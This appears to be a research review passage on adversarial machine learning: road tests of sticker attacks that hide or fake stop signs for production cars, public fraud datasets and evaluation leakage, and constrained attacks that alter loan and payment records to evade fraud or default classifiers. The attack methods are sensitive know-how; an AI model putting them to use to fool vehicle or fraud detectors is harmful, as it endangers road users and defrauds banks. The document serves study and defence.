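| 99% | 90% | Almost certain |

An attack that works 90% of the time in single pictures would therefore hide the sign on only about one drive in three. Earlier researchers had usually averaged success rates over distances, which conceals this difference. Wang and colleagues recalculated the success rates of the three hiding attacks on laboratory models, first for an attacker with full access to the model and then as an average over six models the attacker had not seen.

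| Attack | White-box, average over distances | White-box, hidden throughout | Transfer, average over distances | Transfer, hidden throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

With full access, RP2 worked every time at 25 to 30 metres but only 10% of the time at 5 to 10 metres. Failing at that one range can defeat the attack, because the car would detect the sign there and keep it in memory.

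SIB also has a version that makes a false stop sign appear. Its calculated success rate in transfer was 64.2%, compared with 12.4% for the hiding version. Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the four cars, so the low success rate there is weak evidence of how well false signs would work.

These calculations rest on the questionable assumption that the moments are independent. The same sticker stays on the sign in the same light, so a car that misses the sign in one video frame will probably miss it in the next. In the extreme case, the attack works at all ten moments or at none. An attack with a 90% chance at each moment then has a 90% chance of hiding a sign, instead of 35%, and a 90% chance of producing a false one. The road tests suggest that outcomes cluster, since every combination either always worked or always failed. If each drive had an independent 35% chance of success,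 three successes in a row would happen only about 4% of the time.

The result also depends on how long the car needs to detect a sign. Wang and colleagues averaged over values from 0.05 to 1 second. At 30 mph, a car covers the last 30 metres in 2.2 seconds, which gives it about 2 chances to detect the sign if each takes 1 second and 45 if each takes 0.05 seconds. If the attack succeeds 90% of the time on each chance, the probability of hiding the sign throughout is 79% with 1-second detection and 1% with 0.05-second detection. The 1% figure is less believable because it treats frames 0.05 seconds apart as independent.

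The test cars drove at 5 mph for safety and took six times as long to cover the last 30 metres as they would have at 30 mph. This gave them more chances to detect each sign, so the 6.67% figure may be too low for normal driving.

Wang and colleagues suggest that memory is a major reason why the attacks failed on the road. It can't be the only reason, because all six attacks failed on the car without a memory, and the one car that the attacks fooled stored signs in memory. The commercial networks may also differ too much from the surrogates for the attacks to transfer.

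### An earlier car that misread signs

Attacks were more successful in a test five years earlier. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) printed altered speed-limit signs and drove a production car past them on a test track at 30 to 70 km/h. About 40% of the signs fooled the car, and they did so on almost every lap.

Morgulis and colleagues, who worked for the car-electronics company Harman, trained their own classifiers on German traffic signs. They used the Carlini and Wagner attack and averaged over random changes in angle, size and brightness, as in EOT, so that the pattern would still work after being printed and photographed. They then displayed about 1,500 altered signs on a television screen, photographed them from different positions and ran the photographs through a second classifier. About 100 signs fooled it in more than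 90% of the photographs that it could read correctly without the attack. The team hand-picked the signs to print from this group.

Before adding this step, they had expected fewer than 5% of signs to work on the car. The 40% figure therefore shows what a patient attacker can achieve, since an attacker can also discard the failures and needs only one sign that works. It does not estimate how often an altered sign fools a car.

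The two studies also had different goals. Morgulis and colleagues wanted the car to read a wrong speed and counted an ignored sign as a failure, while Wang and colleagues counted it as a success. In some of the earlier test's successes, the recognition system froze for about a minute instead of misreading the sign. Neither study tested the other's attacks on its own cars, so the two success rates don't show that cars became safer between 2019 and 2024.

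Morgulis and colleagues also describe work by Tencent's Keen Security Lab on a Tesla. The lab set off the automatic wipers by showing a noise pattern on a screen in front of the car. It also found that stickers on the road could create a false traffic lane, but had not demonstrated this in real driving.

### What real attackers do

The attackers in all these tests were researchers. *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, a 2023 paper by Apruzzese and colleagues, compares research on adversarial machine learning with practice. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they could not identify anyone who computes gradients to attack a real-world system. A second account, in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), makes the narrower claim that there is no concrete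 evidence of gradients in attacks on network intrusion detectors. It describes simple changes, made blindly and without access to the model, as the most practical attacks on these detectors.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real cases, most of them from ATLAS, a public catalogue kept by the American research organisation MITRE. Academics had carried out some of the attacks themselves, sometimes against working products but without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. The tests on cloud services and cars fit this description. Mao and colleagues paid for their queries and informed the companies, and Wang and colleagues worked on an empty rooftop car park and reported their results to the manufacturers.

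Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can also cover the sign or take it down, which requires no surrogate model. An adversarial sticker leaves the sign readable to drivers, so it may stay up longer before anyone replaces it. It is unclear whether anyone would find that worth the effort.

The lack of known cases is only moderate evidence that such attacks don't happen. A catalogue can't include an attack that nobody noticed, and a company that notices one may not disclose it. The lack of cases also concerns one method of altering inputs, and attackers can use others. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) makes this point about malware, where an attacker could try random changes and keep whichever works best. With images, Mao and colleagues' random patterns fooled the cloud services more often than the average gradient-based attack did, although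 the changes were larger than image benchmarks usually allow.

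## What do public fraud datasets contain and omit?

The known attacks on image classifiers come mostly from researchers, but criminals try to get past fraud checks every day. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) puts worldwide losses from payment fraud at $9.84 billion in 2011 and $32.39 billion in 2020. Banks keep detailed records of this fraud but publish very few, so most outside researchers rely on the same handful of datasets.

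| Dataset | Origin | Rows | Fraud rate | Features | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European card data | Real card payments | 284,807 | 0.17% | 28 principal components, time, amount | Open Database |
| IEEE-CIS | Real online payments | About 590,000 with labels | 3.5% | Over 400, mostly with masked names | Kaggle competition rules |
| Sparkov | Simulated card payments | About 1.85 million | 0.5% | Merchant, place, amount, cardholder details | Public domain |
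| PaySim | Simulated mobile-money payments | About 6.4 million | 0.13% | Payment type, amount, account balances | Creative Commons |
| Bank Account Fraud | Generated from real account applications | Six sets of 1 million | About 1.1% | 30, with readable names | Creative Commons, non-commercial |

The European card data cover two days in September 2013. Worldline, a payment company, collected them with the Université Libre de Bruxelles. According to the dataset's entry on the data-sharing site OpenML, *creditcard* (Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, 2015), confidentiality prevented them from publishing the original features, so they published 28 principal components, named V1 to V28. Each component is a weighted sum of the original features, and the weights are secret, so a researcher can see that a payment has an unusual V14 but can't tell whether the cause is the shop, the country or something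 else. Only the amount and the time since the first payment are in their original form. A later copy, OpenML's *credit-card-fraud-detection* (2022), lists the Open Database licence.

The IEEE-CIS dataset comes from a 2019 competition that the IEEE Computational Intelligence Society ran with data from the payment company Vesta. It includes card types, email domains and some device data, but Vesta masked the meaning of most columns.

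Sparkov generates fictional cardholders and their purchases. PaySim simulates a mobile-money service and is based on real transaction logs. The dataset's description warns against using PaySim's account balances to detect fraud, because the simulator cancels frauds that it detects and the balances therefore partly reveal which transactions are fraudulent.

Papers on attacks against financial classifiers often add data from Lending Club, a US company that arranged loans between individuals. The label records whether the borrower repaid. This measures default, not fraud, since a borrower who loses a job and stops paying has deceived no one. Researchers group the data with the fraud datasets because both are large financial tables in which the bad outcome is rarer. The Lending Club columns also have plain meanings, and applicants have a motive to misstate some of them, such as income. Roughly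 one finished loan in five ended in default, so the imbalance is much milder than in the fraud datasets.

### What privacy costs

A payment history can show where someone lives, shops and travels, even without a name attached. Banks also keep their fraud checks secret, because a description would help fraudsters avoid them. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, contains an invented but realistic rule because the real rules in their industrial partner's system could not be published.

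Simulation avoids the privacy problem, but Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues consider reliable synthetic card data very difficult to make, because both frauds and genuine payments are diverse and change unpredictably (*Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, 2018). Simulated fraud follows rules that a programmer wrote, so a classifier can score well by learning those rules.

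The Bank Account Fraud suite is a compromise between real and simulated data. It concerns people who apply for an account under a stolen or invented identity, use up its credit line and disappear. The original data come from a large bank and contain over 500,000 applications from eight months. *Fairness-Aware Data Valuation for Supervised Learning* (2023) uses them too, but cites client privacy as the reason for giving no further details, and refers readers to the public suite. Jesus, Pombal and colleagues (2022), in *Turning the Tables*, built the suite in five steps:

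1. They trained 200 fraud detectors and took the features that mattered most to the best five. This gave 43, which they cut to 30 by hand.
2. They added random noise to the records and grouped ages and incomes into bands.
3. They trained 70 generative adversarial networks on the noisy records. In such a pair of networks, one produces artificial rows and the other tries to tell them from real ones. Twenty of the 70 failed to reproduce the monthly pattern of applications and fraud.
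4. They drew 2.5 million rows from a trained generator and kept a million that matched the original months and fraud rates.
5. They removed the possibility of exact copies of real rows.

Jesus and colleagues checked the result by letting each detector wrongly flag 5% of legitimate applications and measuring how much fraud it caught. The table uses the anonymised version of their best generator.

| Training data | Test data | Fraud caught |
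|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | 75.4% |
| Generated | Real | 62.7% |
| Generated | Generated | 56.0% |
| Real | Generated | 37.2% |

A detector trained on generated rows caught most of the real fraud that the best detector caught, so the generator had learned useful patterns. But a detector trained on real applications caught only 37.2% of the generated fraud, so the generated fraud must differ considerably from real fraud. The million rows in each set can't contain more information about fraud than the half-million applications they were generated from. Jesus and colleagues recommend the suite for comparing methods and advise against deploying a model trained on it.

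### Why accuracy hides missed fraud

The European card data contain 284,315 legitimate payments and 492 frauds. A program that labels every payment legitimate is 99.83% accurate (284,315/284,807) but detects none of the frauds.

Suppose another program flags 1,000 payments, of which 400 are frauds. It misses 92 frauds and raises 600 false alarms, so it makes 692 mistakes and has an accuracy of 99.76%. By accuracy, this useful program ranks below the useless one. Two other measures describe it better:

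- Recall is the share of all frauds that the program flags, here 400/492, or 81%.
- Precision is the share of flagged payments that are frauds, here 400/1,000, or 40%.

Because frauds are so rare, these measures become unreliable on small samples. A researcher who takes 10% of the card data to save time has about 28,500 payments and 49 frauds. A 20% test set drawn from that sample has about 5,700 payments and ten frauds, so each fraud caught or missed changes recall by ten percentage points. A detector that catches 80% of fraud in the long run would catch all ten about 11% of the time and six or fewer about 12% of the time, so two equally good detectors could score 100% and 60%. Even with the full table, a 20% test set has only 98 frauds, and a recall of 80% has a sampling error of about eight points either way.

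Recall and precision also depend on how many payments the program flags. PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, covers every possible number of flagged payments. For example, a program might sort the small test set of 5,696 payments from most to least suspicious and rank the ten frauds 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 5th, 8th, 12th, 20th, 40th, 100th and 1,000th.

| Payments flagged | Frauds caught | Recall | Precision |
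|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 30% | 100% |
| 5 | 4 | 40% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 12 | 6 | 60% | 50% |
| 20 | 7 | 70% | 35% |
| 40 | 8 | 80% | 20% |
| 100 | 9 | 90% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100% | 1% |

A common way to calculate PR-AUC is to take the precision at the position of each fraud and average the results:

PR-AUC ≈ (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.8 + 0.625 + 0.5 + 0.35 + 0.2 + 0.09 + 0.01)/10 ≈ 0.56

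If the program had ranked the first of these frauds last, PR-AUC would have fallen to 0.44, so with ten frauds, one case can change this measure by 0.12.

An older measure, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen fraud ranks above a randomly chosen legitimate payment. In the example it is 0.98 out of a maximum of 1, but catching nine of the ten frauds still requires checking 100 payments. ROC-AUC is high because the 91 false alarms are a tiny share of the 5,686 legitimate payments.

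PR-AUC depends on the fraud rate. Ranking transactions at random gives a PR-AUC of about 0.0017 on the European card data and 0.035 on IEEE-CIS, so scores on the two datasets are not comparable.

### How a working system handles a payment

In a public table, a detector is one classifier that sees every payment. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe a card-fraud system with five layers, based on the one their industrial partner uses:

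1. The terminal checks the PIN, the card's status, the balance and the spending limit. For online payments this takes a few milliseconds.
2. Blocking rules refuse obvious frauds. They use only the payment request itself, for example to refuse an internet payment on an unsecured website.
3. Scoring rules examine payments that the system has already authorised. One might give a high fraud score when the cardholder's previous payment took place on another continent less than an hour earlier.
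4. A trained classifier estimates the probability that each authorised payment is fraudulent.
5. Investigators check the most suspicious payments, telephone the cardholders and block any card that a thief has used.

The system adds a summary of the cardholder's history between the blocking rules and the scoring rules, including average spending, the number of payments that day and the place of the last purchase. It needs this history because a €400 purchase may be ordinary for one cardholder and strange for another. The summary also limits what a fraudster can control, since they choose the new payment but can't change the cardholder's earlier ones.

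An experiment on a public dataset tests only the fourth layer, the classifier. The European card data may already have passed through the other layers, since the classifier in such a system receives only payments that the earlier checks let through.

Investigators have time to check only the payments that a classifier ranks as most suspicious. In the system that Carcillo and colleagues studied, they could check 100 alerts a day. The European card data cover two days, so at that rate investigators could check 200 payments. If every one were fraudulent, they would confirm 200 of the 492 frauds, or 41%, though they might find more in practice because one call can reveal several frauds on the same card. Because of this limit, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues recommend measuring how many frauds appear among the alerts that investigators have time to check. Unlike PR-AUC, this measure ignores the order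 of the payments ranked below those alerts.

### Labels that arrive late or never

Public fraud datasets label every payment from the start. In a working system, investigators label only a few payments, but they do so quickly. Other labels come from cardholders who dispute a strange charge on their statement. If nobody disputes a payment for some time, perhaps a month, the system records it as genuine. Some of these payments are frauds that both the system and the cardholder missed.

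The quick labels are also unrepresentative, because investigators check only the payments the current classifier flags. A new type of fraud that the classifier scores low may get no label until a victim complains. Checking payments at random would give more representative labels, but at a fraud rate of 0.2%, 100 random checks a day would find about one fraud every five days. Carcillo and colleagues call such a loss of performance unacceptable for a real system.

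Their system combines two classifiers. One learns from old payments whose labels have settled, and the other from investigators' recent answers:

fraud probability = w × (estimate from old payments) + (1 − w) × (estimate from recent answers)

If w is 0.5 and the two estimates are 0.2 and 0.9, the result is 0.55. So the recent answers can raise the score of a new kind of fraud that rarely appears in the older data.

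The Bank Account Fraud suite has a related gap. It omits applicants the bank turned away, because a bank never learns whether they would have committed fraud. Jesus and colleagues say the bank's early screening was minimal, mainly legal checks and the conditions of the credit card on offer, so the missing group is probably small. Data from a stricter bank would contain less of the fraud that its checks stop.

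### Drift and unequal costs

Concept drift is a change over time in the relation between inputs and labels. Customers shop differently during holidays, and fraudsters drop methods that stop working. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe a classifier that is usually retrained at the end of each day to keep up with these changes.

Two days of card data can't show much about how fraud changes over time. In the bank's account applications, the monthly fraud rate ranged from 0.85% to 1.5% and was higher in the later months. Jesus and colleagues also made five variants of their base set, two of which change between the six training months and the two test months. In one, two added features help identify fraud in the training months but not in the test months. Detection was much worse than in a similar variant where the features stayed useful. Jesus and colleagues compare this to fraudsters learning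 to avoid a detector, but they chose the size of the change, so the drop in detection does not estimate how fast a real detector deteriorates.

A missed fraud costs roughly the amount stolen, while a false alarm takes an investigator's time and annoys a customer. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022), which uses real account applications, says that banks usually want to flag no more than 5% of legitimate applicants. Of 100,000 applicants with a fraud rate of 1.1%, this limit allows 4,945 false alarms. A detector that catches 56% of the fraud, as on the generated data, finds 616 cases, so there are about eight false alarms for each fraud caught. On OpenML, 350 of the 357 recorded runs on the European card data use a scoring rule that weights one kind of error 500 times as heavily as the other. A fixed ratio is crude because it counts a missed €5 fraud the same as a missed €5,000 one.

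The next table matches each part of a working system with the public data that come closest to it.

| Part of the system | Closest public data | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Customer history | Sparkov, IEEE-CIS | Sparkov's customers are invented, and IEEE-CIS has no customer identifier |
| Device data | IEEE-CIS, Bank Account Fraud | Only about a quarter of the labelled IEEE-CIS payments have a device record |
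| Merchant data | Sparkov | The merchants are invented |
| Rules before and after the classifier | PaySim | It marks payments caught by one simple rule |
| Investigators | None | No set records who checked what |
| Delayed labels | None | No set gives the date when each label arrived |
| Selective labels | Bank Account Fraud | Applicants whom the bank screened out are missing |
| Concept drift | Bank Account Fraud, IEEE-CIS | They cover eight and six months |
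| Unequal costs | All sets with payment amounts | The cost of a false alarm is unknown |

No set covers the whole system, and combining them doesn't help, because they describe different customers and different kinds of fraud.

### Resampling before the split

Many published scores on the European card data are too high for a reason that has nothing to do with realism. Researchers often add artificial frauds to the training data so that a classifier doesn't ignore the rare class. The usual method, SMOTE, takes a fraud xᵢ and a similar fraud xₖ and creates a point between them:

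new fraud = xᵢ + δ(xₖ − xᵢ), with δ a random number from 0 to 1

For two frauds with features (2, 4) and (4, 8) and a δ of 0.25, SMOTE creates a synthetic fraud with features (2.5, 5). This is legitimate if the researcher sets the test data aside first. If the researcher runs SMOTE on the whole table before splitting it, the synthetic fraud may land in the test set while the two frauds that produced it are in the training set. The classifier is then tested on data derived from its own training data, which is a form of data leakage.

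Balancing the classes in the European card data takes 283,823 artificial frauds, or about 577 for each real one. A 20% test set drawn afterwards contains about 56,900 frauds, and fewer than 100 of them are real.

In *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance*, Hayat and Magnier (2025) tabulated 20 papers on this dataset. In about half, they found or suspected that the researchers had resampled the data before splitting it. They did not choose the papers at random, so this is not an estimate for the whole field, and some of their other complaints are matters of taste, such as the number of output units in a network. Vague descriptions of methods are also a problem, because readers can't tell whether a score is valid.

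Hayat and Magnier then made the mistake on purpose. A network with no hidden layer reached 93.9% recall and 97.6% precision, and one with 16 hidden units reached 99.9% and 99.2%. They attribute these results to leakage, but they did not run the same networks with the steps in the correct order. Frauds also made up half of their test set, as their accuracy figures confirm, which makes precision look far better than it would be at the real fraud rate.

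The smaller network's scores imply that it flagged about 2.3% of legitimate payments. At that rate, it would raise about 6,570 false alarms on the original table and catch 462 frauds, a precision of about 7%. The same calculation gives the larger network a precision of about 18%, even assuming its 99.9% recall is genuine. A network without a hidden layer has too few adjustable weights to memorise much, so its high reported precision probably owes more to the balanced test set than to leaked information.

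In *Impact of Sampling Techniques and Data Leakage on XGBoost Performance*, Kabane (2024) tested XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, and resampled only after the split. The table compares some of the results with those of an earlier XGBoost paper that Kabane cites.

| Treatment | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| SMOTE before the split (earlier paper) | 99.9% | 100% |
| SMOTE after the split | 93.0% | 92.5% |
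| No resampling | 96.5% | 91.5% |

*The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) calls this a controlled comparison, but the two papers may differ in more than the order of steps. Kabane's results also suggest that SMOTE was hardly worth using, since it raised recall by one point and lowered precision by 3.5.

Other fields provide better evidence that the order of splitting and resampling matters. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) describes more than 20 studies of premature birth whose near-perfect scores fell sharply when later researchers split the data before resampling. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* tested data on customers who leave a telephone company. The inflation disappeared when heavier penalties for errors on the rare class replaced SMOTE, even though they were still applied before the split. This is expected, because penalties create no new rows. In the SMOTE review, 36 of 71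 method papers don't report the order, and 34 state that they resampled only the training data.

### Random instead of time-ordered splits

Leakage can happen without SMOTE. The usual random split mixes earlier and later payments, so a classifier can learn from frauds that happened after those in the test set, or from other frauds on the same cards. If a thief makes five payments and each has a 20% chance of going into the test set, there is a 67% chance that some land in the training set and some in the test set. In a working system, investigators would block the card after the first fraud they confirmed.

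The European card data have no card numbers, so researchers can't keep each card's payments together when they split the data into training and test sets. About 9,100 of the 284,807 rows also seem to repeat the 28 components of another row, because each component has only 275,663 distinct values. A random 80/20 split puts one row of such a pair in the training set and the other in the test set 32% of the time.

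Jesus and colleagues train on the first six months of data and test on the last two, so that models don't train on data from after the test period begins. They describe this split as common practice in fraud detection. Hayat and Magnier found that most card-fraud papers did not split by time, but they did not measure how much this raised the scores. Researchers could measure it on the European card data by training on the first day and testing on the second, though a one-day gap would show little about fraud methods that change over weeks or months.

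## When is an altered transaction a valid attack?

An image stays an image after small changes to its pixels, but a small change to a row in a table can produce a record that could not exist. Classifiers work with numbers, so researchers usually use one-hot encoding, which splits a field such as card type into one column per brand, with a 1 for the right brand and a 0 for the others. With two brands, a Visa card is (1, 0) and a Mastercard is (0, 1). An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.5 can change (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), a card that is half Visa and half Mastercard. Switching brands requires changing both columns by 1, so a budget of at least 0.5 but below 1 allows this mixture and rules out a switch to the other brand, the only change that makes sense. Smaller budgets allow milder mixtures.

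Other rules connect several columns. In the Lending Club data, the monthly instalment I follows from the amount lent L, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months t:

I = L × r(1 + r)^t / ((1 + r)^t − 1)

For a loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months, (1.01)³⁶ is about 1.431, so the instalment is 10,000 × 0.01 × 1.431/0.431, or about 332. PGD treats each column as independent. If a lower instalment makes the classifier more likely to rate the loan as safe, PGD might reduce it to 315 and leave the other columns alone. The change is only 5%, and 315 is an ordinary instalment, but 36 payments of 315 at this rate repay a loan of about 9,480, not 10,000, so the record is inconsistent. A borrower could get an instalment of 315 only by changing something else, such as by borrowing less.

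### Feasible, mutable and affordable

A realistic attack on a table has to meet three separate requirements:

- Feasibility: the altered row must be a feasible record, one that obeys the rules a real record must obey. These cover the type and range of each value and the relations between columns.
- Mutability: the attacker may change only mutable features. Borrowers state their own income, but a credit bureau holds their payment history.
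- Cost: the attacker must be able to afford the changes and still gain from the attack.

A change can meet one requirement and fail another, as these changes to the 10,000 loan show.

| Change | Feasible? | Mutable? | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instalment lowered to 315, nothing else changed | No | No | Does not arise |
| Fewer missed payments in the bureau's record | Yes | No | Does not arise |
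| Loan amount lowered to 9,480, instalment recalculated | Yes | Yes | 520 less to spend |
| Higher stated income | Yes | Yes | Risk of a check |

The usual norms don't measure how much a change to a transaction costs the attacker or whether the attacker can make it at all. Two changes of the same L2 size can differ enormously in cost, and one of them may be impossible.

Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, reviewed 53 studies that proposed attacks on tabular models. Of these, 38 respected the types and ranges of features, 33 respected mutability (which features an attacker can change), and 28 respected relations between columns. Only 13 did all three. Five of the studies were about finance, and only one of the 53 measured success by the money a bank would lose.

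An attack's validity also depends on whether the alteration changes the true label. A payment with a stolen card is fraud whatever the thief types into the form, and a borrower who lies about income is as likely to default as before. But a borrower who really asks for less money may be less likely to default, so a classifier that changes its answer may be right. Dyrmishi and colleagues similarly note that changing "employed" to "unemployed" alters only one field but can rightly lead a lender to refuse the loan. Only six of the studies considered whether an altered record keeps its meaning.

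In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) argue that an attacker's costs can matter more than whether a change is noticeable, and that some successful attacks are worth more than others. According to Dyrmishi and colleagues, Kireev and colleagues also consider the threat real whenever the attacker succeeds with a feasible record, even if its true label has changed. This is sensible for a bank, but it makes robust accuracy harder to interpret, because some of the classifier's supposed mistakes may be correct answers.

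### Attacks that keep the record valid

The simplest way to enforce the rules is to run an image attack and throw away the impossible records, but this can leave almost nothing. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, instead put the rules into the attack. Their first method, C-PGD, turns each rule into a penalty that is zero when the record obeys it and grows as the record moves away from obeying it. The attacker then looks for the change that maximises

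loss(x) − sum of the penalties for x

If a must equal b, the penalty is |a − b|, so an instalment of 315 that should be 332 gets a penalty of 17. If a may not exceed b, the penalty is max(0, a − b), so a record with 12 open accounts out of a total of 10 gets a penalty of 2. (The real method scales the columns first.) Some rules have no useful gradient, and for these C-PGD repairs the record after each step.

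Their second method, MoEvA2, uses an evolutionary search and no gradients:

1. Start with many copies of the original row, which already obeys every rule.
2. Combine pairs of rows by exchanging stretches of columns, then randomly alter some of the mutable features.
3. Score each row on three things: how strongly the classifier still favours the class the attacker wants to escape, the distance from the original row, and the total penalty for broken rules.
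4. Keep the rows that no other row beats on all three scores, and repeat from step 2.

They tried both methods on 4,000 Lending Club loans that a neural network had classified as likely to default.

| Attack | Found a record that obeys the rules | Fooled the network, rules ignored | Did both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0% | 22.2% | 0% |
| PGD, then a solver to restore the rules | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |
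| C-PGD | 61.7% | 22.0% | 9.9% |
| MoEvA2 | 100% | 99.9% | 97.5% |

Cleaning up the altered records afterwards doesn't work, as the second row shows. The solver rarely found a legal record nearby, and when it did, the network classified that record correctly. Someone who ran only PGD would have reported that this network resists every attack, even though a valid attack existed for nearly every loan.

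MoEvA2 also works on random forests, which have no gradients. It succeeded on 41.5% of the loans against a random forest, and retraining the forest on MoEvA2's adversarial examples cut this rate to 3.9%. The same defence helped the neural network much less, lowering the attack's success rate from 97.5% to 85.2%.

Simonetto and colleagues also tried a defence that applies only to tabular data. They added columns computed from pairs of important features, each recording whether exactly one of the two is above its average. An attacker who moves a feature past its average must also change the extra column to match. This stopped C-PGD completely, but MoEvA2 still succeeded against the neural network on 80.4% of loans. The extra columns give C-PGD no useful gradient, so part of the apparent protection against it is probably gradient masking.

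Because MoEvA2 is slow and C-PGD is weak, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) built a better gradient attack, CAPGD, in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*. It takes its step-size rule from AutoAttack's version of PGD, adds momentum, and starts from both the original row and a random point nearby. After each step, it repairs any column that a formula determines, such as the instalment. Their full method, the Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA), runs CAPGD on every row, then MoEvA2 on the rows where CAPGD failed.

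CAA's two parts, CAPGD and MoEvA2, succeed on different records. On one Lending Club network, VIME, CAPGD reduced accuracy to 2.6%, MoEvA2 to 24.1% and CAA to 2.4%. On another, TabTransformer, CAPGD reduced it to 27.1%, MoEvA2 to 10.7% and CAA to 7.9%. CAA can also save time. On a third network, RLN, it took 10 seconds, while MoEvA2 alone took 50.

None of these methods accounts for what a change costs. According to Dyrmishi and colleagues, the method of Kireev and colleagues builds a network of feasible records, in which each link is an allowed change with a price. It then searches for the cheapest route from the original record to one that the classifier gets wrong. Suppose a new email address costs €1, a new phone number €10 and a new delivery address €40, and that a payment gets through either with the first two changes or with the third alone. The L0 norm counts changes, so it ranks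 the new delivery address as the smaller attack, although the other two changes cost only €11 together. A fraudster with only €10 to spend can't afford either attack, and one who stands to gain only €8 would lose money on both.

### TabularBench

In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) used CAA to compare more than 200 neural networks. They looked for public datasets with real records, clearly defined columns and rules connecting those columns, and found only five. Lending Club is the only financial one, and the others cover phishing addresses, malware, botnet traffic and the survival of intensive-care patients. Their criteria exclude simulated payments such as Sparkov and PaySim, and the European card data, whose columns have no published meaning.

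The benchmark uses an L2 budget of 0.5 and attacks only the class that matters most in each dataset, such as loans that end in default. An attack that produces an impossible record counts as a failure. The table shows the share of defaulting Lending Club loans that five kinds of network classified correctly.

| Network | Clean | Under CAA | Clean, after adversarial training | Under CAA, after adversarial training |
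|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 7.9% | 73.9% | 70.3% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 0.0% | 69.5% | 63.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 2.4% | 65.5% | 10.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 53.6% | 15.6% | 12.1% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Before adversarial training, the five networks are almost equally accurate on clean loans, but under attack one keeps most of its accuracy and the other four lose nearly all of theirs. Clean accuracy is therefore a poor guide for choosing among them. Adversarial training worked very well for TabTransformer and RLN, but it caused TabNet to miss every default.

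A useless network that predicted default for every applicant would still score 100% in all four columns, because the benchmark attacks only loans that really defaulted. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy report precision separately, which would reveal the problem.

Among networks with ordinary training, robustness to attacks that ignore the rules had no relation to robustness to attacks that obey them, so the first kind was also a poor substitute for the second. Adding artificial training rows helped in many cases, but no method of making them was best everywhere. The simplest method, which combines half the columns from one row with the other half from another row of the same class, came first most often, in 7 of 20 combinations of network and dataset. Rows mixed this way can easily break the instalment formula, so training data can be useful without being valid.

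Like AutoAttack scores, these figures are upper bounds. *TabularBench* reports that an undefended RLN network caught 94.1% of botnet traffic under attack with 100 rounds of evolutionary search. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, the figure for the same kind of network fell below 40% with 200 rounds and to zero with 1,000. Even the standard search, which tries 100 new rows in each of 100 rounds, needs about 10,000 queries per record, and few lenders would answer that many applications from one person.

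An evaluation can also give impossible records less weight instead of counting them as failures. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents AURORA, a tool that gives less weight to altered records that are far from the original, with an extra penalty for broken one-hot columns. But the penalty applies only beyond a certain distance, so an impossible record close to the original can still count in full. The tool can also run attacks that round whole-number fields and restore one-hot columns. Its published checks do not cover relations such as the instalment formula.

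### FraudBench

In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested how much the results change when only the handling of rules differs. Their benchmark covers the European card data, IEEE-CIS, Sparkov and Lending Club. They drew 10% of each dataset and split it at random into 60% for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing. On each dataset they trained a small neural network, XGBoost, and an ensemble that averages the predictions of these two and a logistic regression. They repeated everything with three random seeds.

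The main attack is CAPGD with ten steps and an L∞ budget of 0.1. Each numerical column is first rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, so the attacker can move a value by up to a tenth of the column's original standard deviation. If payment amounts have a standard deviation of €200, the attacker can move them by €20, which is enough to turn a €5 payment into one of −€15.

They compare these protocols:

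- Protocol A ignores the rules.
- Protocol B runs the same attack as A and filters out invalid records afterwards.
- Protocol C1 corrects the record after every attack step, which they call projection. On Lending Club, it overwrites the instalment with the value from the formula. On IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, it sets the largest value in each group of one-hot columns to 1 and the others to 0.
- Protocol C2 adds a mask to C1. The mask is a list with a 1 for each mutable feature and a 0 for each of the others, and the attack multiplies every step by it.

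If a step would change loan amount, credit history and stated income by (−0.1, +0.1, +0.1), the mask (1, 0, 1) reduces it to (−0.1, 0, +0.1).

A flip is any change in the classifier's answer, and a valid flip is a flip in a record that obeys all the rules. The table shows results for the undefended neural network, with counts averaged over the three runs. The network's clean PR-AUC, which measures how well it ranks the rare bad cases above the rest, was 0.308 on Lending Club, 0.433 on IEEE-CIS and 0.626 on Sparkov.

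| Dataset | Protocol | PR-AUC under attack | Valid records | Valid flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | A | 0.105 | 0.1% | 3.7 |
| Lending Club | C1 | 0.105 | 77.6% | 2,071.0 |
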